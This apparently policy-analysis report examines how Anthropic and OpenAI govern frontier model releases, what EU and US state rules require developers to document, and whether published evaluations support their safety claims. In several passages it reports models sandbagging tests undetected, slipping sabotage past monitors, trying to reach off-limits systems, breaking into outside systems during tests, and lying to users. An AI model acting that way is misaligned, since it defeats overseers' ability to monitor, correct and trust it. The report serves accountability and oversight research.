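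Anthropic also rated the model's overall risk as very low in a risk report on misaligned behaviour. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different harms. Criminals could use a model to shut down hospitals even if the model had no dangerous goals of its own and the attacks didn't destabilise the world. But someone who saw only the "very low" rating might have thought Anthropic considered the model safe for general release.

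The decision shows that Anthropic will sometimes be more careful than its policy requires. However, because the decision was made outside the policy, the policy had no rule for when to lift the restriction or who had to agree.

### GPT-6 Astra's cyber features

OpenAI's framework governed the release of GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had placed the model at the Critical level. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI considered the risk of severe harm from attackers misusing the model and from the model acting without permission. It concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimised both risks.

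On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, before any classifiers or monitoring were applied. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through the Daybreak Blue programme. When it first warned about Astra's abilities in August, OpenAI had argued that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. The company acknowledged that the limits would prevent some of this defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

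Restricting access fits the framework, but the framework hadn't specified how good safeguards had to be at the Critical level. OpenAI explained what it required in the same post that announced Astra was ready for release. Readers couldn't check whether 91.5 per cent met a standard set in advance, or whether OpenAI would also have accepted 80 per cent.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI weighed this against evidence that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. It also found no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside ordinary text.

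In effect, OpenAI accepted a weaker safeguard because it thought another had become stronger. The choice is defensible, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the evidence against it. But the two safeguards aren't independent, because good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if the model is also better at hiding bad behaviour.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because it was less honest than Astra and more willing to act without permission. OpenAI had justified Astra's release partly by calling it "our most aligned model to date", so it couldn't simply reuse that argument for a successor that behaved worse. In November, OpenAI cited the decision as an example of holding back a model that needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

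The Preparedness Framework could have led to the same decision. It requires protections against misbehaviour by models with High or Critical cyber ability, and it counts lying to a user as evidence that a model doesn't reliably follow instructions. But OpenAI had also tightened its alignment requirements after the Hugging Face breach, and "safety standards" could refer to either set of requirements. If SAG found that the safeguards were insufficient, the framework worked as intended. If the executives held the model back on their own judgement, the public was relying on those particular people, whose successors might decide differently.

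## What must developers document for regulators?

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote and can rewrite most of the standards they apply to their own models, but they have less control over what they must document for regulators. The EU has been able to enforce its rules for advanced models since August 2, 2026, and California, New York and Illinois also have laws. The EU requires the most detail, but nearly all of it goes to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and the public sees little of it.

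The main document for EU regulators is the Model Report, which is described in the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers to comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

### What goes into a Model Report

According to the Code's text, as reproduced by Future of Life Institute, the developer starts the report by explaining how it built the model, what the model can do, how it tends to behave and which tools it can use. The developer lists the versions on the market or in use, with any differences in their risks and protections. It also provides the rules the model is meant to follow, including the topics it should refuse and its system prompt.

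An accurate list of versions would have shown that Anthropic's contractor platforms lacked classifiers. But Anthropic could have overlooked those platforms when making the list, as it did in its first Risk Report.

The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed, whether outsiders influenced the decision, and, in detail, why the remaining risk is acceptable under the criteria it set in advance. It must name foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. If one of those conditions later occurs, the developer must update the report, so the AI Office can hold it to the conditions it named.

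The longest part covers the evidence. It includes:

- every test result that helps to explain the risks, with the methods of scoring and elicitation;
- a comparison of the risk with protections in place and the risk from the model at its full ability;
- the assumptions and uncertainties behind the assessment;
- the protections against misuse and theft, and the known limits of the safety measures;
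- an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ.

For each relevant test, the developer must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let the AI Office read the model's actual answers, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If the model misunderstood the task in 10 per cent of runs, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that five random samples included none of those runs. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for more samples but may not realise that it needs them.

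The developer must attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If no independent evaluator tested the model, the report must give one of the two reasons the Code accepts: the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than one already assessed, or the developer made reasonable efforts and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. Evaluators who do take part should get deep access. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safety measures as examples.

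This duty is firmer than OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" outside advice. The second exception could still become a loophole, because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks. A developer that asks them late may find none available, although it has to justify that outcome in writing.

Finally, the developer must report changes that could affect how the whole field manages risk. One of the Code's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. OpenAI disclosed a similar change in September, when it said that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

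### When the AI Office receives it

| Document | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer must approve it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market |
| Full report, if the developer sends an interim one first | Up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith |
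| Updated report | Within five business days of the developer approving the update |
| First report of a serious incident | From two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to health or property; five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Later incident reports | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, with a final report within 60 days after that |

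A developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report, or even to read it. An interim report contains the reasons for proceeding and the changes that affect the wider field, but it can omit the test results, so the AI Office could receive the developer's conclusion three weeks before the evidence. Three weeks is roughly a third of the time that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest flagship, which was about two months.

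The five-day limit for updates also leaves companies some leeway, because it starts only when the company approves the update. Under the Code, the company should finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning that it needs one. But the reasons for updating are broad and include serious incidents and near misses involving a similar model, so one developer's accident might oblige another to review its own report.

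Developers must keep detailed descriptions of each model, its tests and its safety measures for at least ten years after release. They must also track their key decisions, but they don't have to compile those records in one place until the AI Office asks. By then, the people who made a decision may have left the company.

The Code requires a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", meaning the large-scale harms that the rules for advanced models address. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and protections, and the developer can remove commercial secrets and details that would help an attacker. OpenAI's system cards are already more detailed than that.

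Developers send the unredacted report to the AI Office, which must treat it as confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act. Developers may redact only what national security laws require them to.

### Who has to comply

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the duties for such models. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the limit within a few years, which would leave the AI Office able to give each one less attention.

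Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had not signed as of July 2026.

Meta still has to obey the law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for developers of the most advanced models: evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A company that hasn't signed the Code can choose how to show that it meets these duties, as the Future of Life Institute notes, but it then has to persuade the AI Office that its method is good enough. Signatories have a lighter administrative burden because regulators assume that following the Code satisfies the Act.

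Signatories to the Code have accepted its 15-day delay and five random samples, but a company outside the Code could propose other terms. If its documents follow a different format, the AI Office may struggle to compare the company's models with a rival's.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can also interview employees during an investigation (Financial Express, *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*). The Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

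The maximum fine for a developer of these models is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, which gives it a strong financial reason not to submit a misleading report.

The AI Office first used these powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates this to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data or joined informal talks.

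The letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that, for some AI systems, a company can decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. Mondaq also describes requests for information in general as legally binding. If the AI Office finds the answers insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself.

The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission left some developers out of the requests because it was already in close dialogue with them. On October 9, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put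 it on the market.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission privately about their hacking incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later found these voluntary accounts insufficient, according to an October Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. The office was then gathering evidence and had not announced any violation or fine.

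In November, the Commission sent the two companies further questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The Code already requires developers to disclose such changes, so this question suggests that the Commission wanted more information than it had received, or wanted to check what it had.

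A fine would probably also raise the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during a test. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both describe doubts about how far the rules reach. In September, Google reported another case, in which a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test.

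The Code supports a broad reading because it calls for developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* reports that a Commission spokesman took a similar position on Anthropic's cyber models in April. But the Model Report isn't due until a model goes on the market, so a company could run a dangerous model internally for months before it had to send the AI Office a report. The Hugging Face breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased model, for which a report wasn't yet due.

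### The American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold.

| | EU Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
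|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is documented | A Model Report for each model; serious incidents | A safety framework; a transparency report for each new model; risks from internal use; critical safety incidents | Safety protocols; safety incidents | An independent audit |
| Who sees it | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public sees the framework and transparency reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the rest | The public sees the protocols; the state gets the incident reports | An auditor from outside the company |
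| When | By release, with updates; incidents within 2 to 15 days | By release; internal-use summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | From January 1, 2027; incidents within 72 hours | Every year from 2028 |

California requires developers to disclose more to the public than the EU does. A large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. California's law doesn't require anything like the EU's random samples or six-month plans.

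The summaries on internal use address a weakness in the EU's timetable, because the developer has to send them even if it isn't about to release anything. But only the Office of Emergency Services receives them, and they cover only the assessments the developer has made.

California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events in which someone dies or is injured. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore count as a serious cybersecurity breach in the EU but might not be reportable in California.

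Illinois's audits may be the largest addition, because an auditor can check whether a company actually followed its written procedures. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 also covers internal controls and an external auditor, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

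### One document for several regulators

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as the safety framework that SB 53 requires in California and as the public summary of a fuller framework under the Code in the EU. An American subsidiary is responsible for complying in California and an Irish one in the EU. OpenAI's response plan for AI safety incidents also covers several laws, and staff check each incident against the reporting rules that apply. A separate cybersecurity plan may cover some reportable incidents too.

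The approach makes sense because the laws overlap so much, and it spares staff from maintaining two sets of definitions that could become inconsistent. METR wrote its example framework this way, drawing mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53.

OpenAI extends the idea to individual models, which is harder. It says its EU Model Reports are "referred to as 'Transparency Reports'" under California's SB 53. But SB 53 requires developers to publish transparency reports, and a Model Report contains information that a developer would rarely publish, such as its plans for the next six months. OpenAI adds that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards, and SB 53 allows developers to put the required information there. There will therefore probably be at least two versions of the same assessment, a full one for the AI Office and a shorter one for everyone else.

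Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Google supplements its model cards with reports on particular models under its Frontier Safety Framework, including one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Anyone comparing the three companies has to work out which documents carry legal duties, since a company can abandon a voluntary promise without breaking the law.

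### What the duties add

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Model Report to the model cards that developers already publish. The two cover similar subjects, but developers choose what goes into a model card, while a Model Report must include any unfavourable test result that matters to the risk. Developers must also show the AI Office the passages they would redact from the public version, so it should be able to read caveats like those about security controls that Anthropic redacted from its August Risk Report.

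Unlike METR, the AI Office doesn't need to stay on good terms with a company to get documents from it. Staff can also report to the office directly through the Commission's confidential whistleblower tool, which would help if the report left out an employee's objection.

The main limitation of EU oversight is that it starts from what companies report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has added 38 people to the AI Office, but the Code's drafters wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit alone, hired on terms that could attract experts from leading AI companies.

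Confidentiality also limits the benefit. Some of it is necessary for security, but outsiders can't see which objections the AI Office has raised, how a developer answered them, or whether a company was as confident in its Model Report as in its public system card. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage large discrepancies between the two documents. However, the state's attorney general might have to obtain the Model Report before proving a discrepancy.

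## Does the published evidence support the stated conclusions?

The AI Office can ask developers for test results that the public never sees. Everyone else has to judge a developer's determination from system cards and other published reports. Outside audits since 2025 suggest that developers publish enough to justify adding safeguards as a precaution, but often not enough to show that a model is below a threshold.

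### What a reader needs

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief, recommends asking what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. To answer these questions about a threshold, a reader needs:

- the threshold in terms that someone could test, such as how much more often a novice would have to succeed with the model's help;
- the result that would have changed the decision;
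- the elicitation, including which version the developer tested, with what tools and how many attempts;
- a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same test;
- the uncertainty, including the margin of error and any doubts about what the test measures.

Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 62 per cent on a virology test and concludes that the model is below the safety threshold for biology. The score is fairly reassuring if experts average 90 per cent and the developer had said in advance that a score over 75 would count against the model. It looks more like a warning if experts average 40 per cent and the developer never said what score would be worrying.

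Developers don't always write testable thresholds. Google's September 2025 framework sets its cyber threshold at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". To check whether a model crosses it, an outsider would need to know how much harm cyberattacks already do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion a year, but the 90 per cent confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

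OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, so tests match it more closely. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. They propose measuring misuse in a common unit, expected harm, which is the number of attempted attacks times the chance of success times the harm from each success. When they tried this for biology, they found too little evidence to support even a minimum figure. Readers probably can't expect a precise biology threshold yet, but developers could already supply the other items on the list.

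### Reports from 2025

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on his website AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman compares what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic claimed about biology and cyber risks with the results they published. He concludes that the companies usually didn't explain why their results meant a model was safe, even though the models often scored well on the tests. OpenAI, for example, may have had a good reason to keep o3 below its High threshold for biology, but it didn't give one, although the model scored close to the top of one test and matched or beat experts on three others.

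Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating their models through weak elicitation. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. Other researchers reran some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Stein-Perlman agreed with Meta that its model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests couldn't support that conclusion. He admits to cherry-picking these examples because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis, so they don't establish how common such large errors are.

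Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined eight developers and were more sympathetic. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that a computer can mark, made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. A low score on a benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret. For example, one benchmark tests whether models can spot errors inserted into public laboratory protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

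Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely justified in applying its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. This is compatible with Stein-Perlman's criticism, because applying safeguards as a precaution requires less evidence than ruling out a dangerous capability. Ambiguous scores can therefore justify Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 but not OpenAI's on o3.

A few months later, Stein-Perlman noted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities. The companies had largely stopped making the claim he had criticised, and their case for safety now depended on classifiers and on securing the model weights.

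### Scoring the reports

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, results, baselines and interpretation. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

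Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used the standard to score the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers rated the reporting independently, and then all three settled disagreements. They then invited the companies' safety teams to comment. Anthropic's report met, at least partly, no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any test, and Google's no more than 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

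Much of this would be easy to improve, since 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one of the three reports. But none of the reports gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated what results would have overturned its conclusions.

The missing details can change what a result means. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Google models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other published work, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of one test, but it makes the model look much more capable than Google's chart did.

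OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test by SecureBio, which suggested that o3 was no better. But OpenAI had used an easy format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI released its report before SecureBio published this recommended format, but anyone who relied on the original scores would have missed o3's improvement.

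All three scorers had helped write the standard, and the reports they scored were published before it existed. The scores measure how fully a developer described its tests, so a bad test described thoroughly would score well.

### Audits from 2026

Newer audits matter more because the models and the reports have changed a great deal. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It finds that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the results depended on internal software, private methods or very large computing budgets. OpenAI and Google had similar problems, and Anthropic gave more information than either about rival models and about test questions that had leaked into training. However, Anthropic no longer disclosed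 some details about leaked questions that it used to give.

Simula's researchers were most critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. UK AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that change what the model does, and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this, but under a reassuring headline. The researchers found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. A sevenfold rise could be from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent, so readers need the underlying rates to judge whether the headline was misleading.

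The researchers also objected that Anthropic had added a safeguard that weakened the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outside tester could also mistake the weakened performance for the model's real ability. Anthropic later revised the card. The newer text, reproduced in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, describes a safeguard that passes requests for work on developing language models to an Opus model. This appears to replace the safeguard the researchers criticised.

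Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, could not replace the very specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that this conclusion depends mostly on red-teaming with experts and non-experts, in which the models did not show good strategic judgement or give expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic hadn't introduced a new automated test for this threshold since May.

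Relying on red-teaming makes sense because it is closer to what an attacker would do than a multiple-choice quiz is. But outsiders can't repeat it, and the result depends on who took part and how hard they tried. *Audit Cards* (2025), a survey of evaluation reports, found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. These omissions matter more as developers rely more on people's judgement. METR raised a similar objection to Anthropic's February argument about automated research. It accepted that the risk was low, but not that a staff survey had shown it.

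OpenAI has improved its reporting of elicitation. Its *GPT-5.6* system card shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score, so readers can see whether the model is still improving at the highest setting. OpenAI also turned off its biological content filters for an outside tester, SecureBio, which published its own findings in the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio described the model as highly capable on all its biology benchmarks. Readers can compare these findings with OpenAI's account, which they couldn't do for most of the private tests in the 2025 reports.

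### How far a score can be from real help

o3 scored 44 per cent on the SecureBio test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. A laboratory trial that summer tested what novices could do with o3 and similar models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety classifiers. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, which together model the steps for making a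 virus from its genetic sequence.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent), though chance could explain that difference. They struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

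So few people finished that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI modestly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison. They also found that participants with AI got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps.

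This is good evidence that benchmark scores in mid-2025 overstated how much the models could help a beginner in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish. Fewer did, which left only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, and few developers could run a study that large before every launch.

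The trial also can't show what newer models would do. The strongest models available were Claude Opus 4 and, in the last few weeks, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. A newer model that gets the DNA sequences right might remove one of the main obstacles. The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which made their task easier than an attacker's, but they had only eight weeks and limited practice with AI. Because the trial involved novices, it provides little evidence about the higher thresholds, which concern help for experts and well-resourced teams.

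It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 5.2 per cent figure as evidence that Astra or Mythos 5.1 is safe.

### Three conclusions checked

The table applies the checklist to a finding from each of the three companies that a model was below a threshold for biological or similar weapons.

| | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) |
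|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Can't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon | Needn't be treated as Critical in biology | Lacks dangerous ability with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Testable threshold | Partly: it specifies the kind of expertise, but not how much the model must replace | Partly: four prediction tasks stand in for help with designing a new threat | Partly: it refers to "key bottleneck stages", but not to how much progress through them counts |
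| Result that would have changed the decision | Better judgement, ideas and advice in red-teaming, but how much better is a matter of opinion | Scores above the indicative thresholds would have counted against the conclusion | Google didn't name one |
| Elicitation | Red-teaming with experts and non-experts, as well as automated tests | Best scores reported; OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings | No full account |
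| Human baseline | Uplift trials with human participants | No direct comparison in the thresholds, though 14 outside experts helped set them | None in the report |
| Uncertainty | Error bars on test scores can't capture doubts about human judgement | OpenAI calls three of the four thresholds preliminary | Confidence intervals for the virology test |

OpenAI's conclusion is the easiest to check. Astra missed all four thresholds, so a reader who accepts the tasks and thresholds has good reason to accept the conclusion. The main doubt is whether predicting the results of these experiments is a good measure of the ability to design a weapon.

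Anthropic's evidence may be more realistic, but readers have to trust the people who judged the model's performance. Google's published evidence didn't support its conclusion, because a model that matches or beats experts on six tests could plausibly help with the stages Google was worried about. Google's report is more than a year older than the others, though, and the company has since begun publishing separate reports under its safety framework.

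A developer can make a finding easier to check by comparing the model with a stronger one. Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its automated-research threshold because it performed worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold, the conclusion about Sonnet 5 is hard to dispute.

When a developer bases a model's risk rating on an earlier model's, any mistake about the earlier model carries over. In July 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 that rating and saw no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating to low because of the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. A reader could not have anticipated this change by checking the comparisons in the July card.

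### What secrecy and judgement explain

Developers defend the gaps in their reports by arguing that some details are too dangerous to publish. Anthropic promised to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". The danger is a good reason to withhold a grading rubric for a bioweapons plan or questions that name a particular pathogen. It may also justify withholding some elicitation methods, since an attacker could copy them. Developers may also have commercial reasons to keep those methods private.

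Security concerns don't explain the missing human baselines. In Google's case, other researchers had already published them. Nor do they explain why Anthropic didn't specify the range of possible scores in its Opus 4 uplift trial, an omission that Ho and Berg thought had little to do with security. Publishing the number of questions, the margin of error or the answer format wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

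Even when details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can do more than omit them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement of its findings. Developers can also publish example questions with the most sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI did in 2024.

Developers also argue that they base a determination on all the evidence together, so no single score could have reversed it. This is a fair reason not to set a rigid pass mark, particularly when tests become too easy within months, and Reed and colleagues agree. But a developer can weigh everything and still explain which evidence mattered most. For instance, Anthropic could say before red-teaming that it will treat a model as over the threshold if two of five expert teams produce a workable plan with the model's help. It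 could later depart from that rule if it explained why.

Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether a developer weighed the evidence carefully or decided to launch and then looked for reasons. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi (2026) observes that companies now use these documents to answer publicly for their models, even when the evidence that matters most to the decision stays private.

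*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong commentary, says Anthropic and OpenAI have largely acted responsibly so far when test results left room for judgement. Its author doesn't expect the same of less advanced developers, except perhaps Google, and argues that a process that relies so heavily on good faith can't be the basis for robust regulation.
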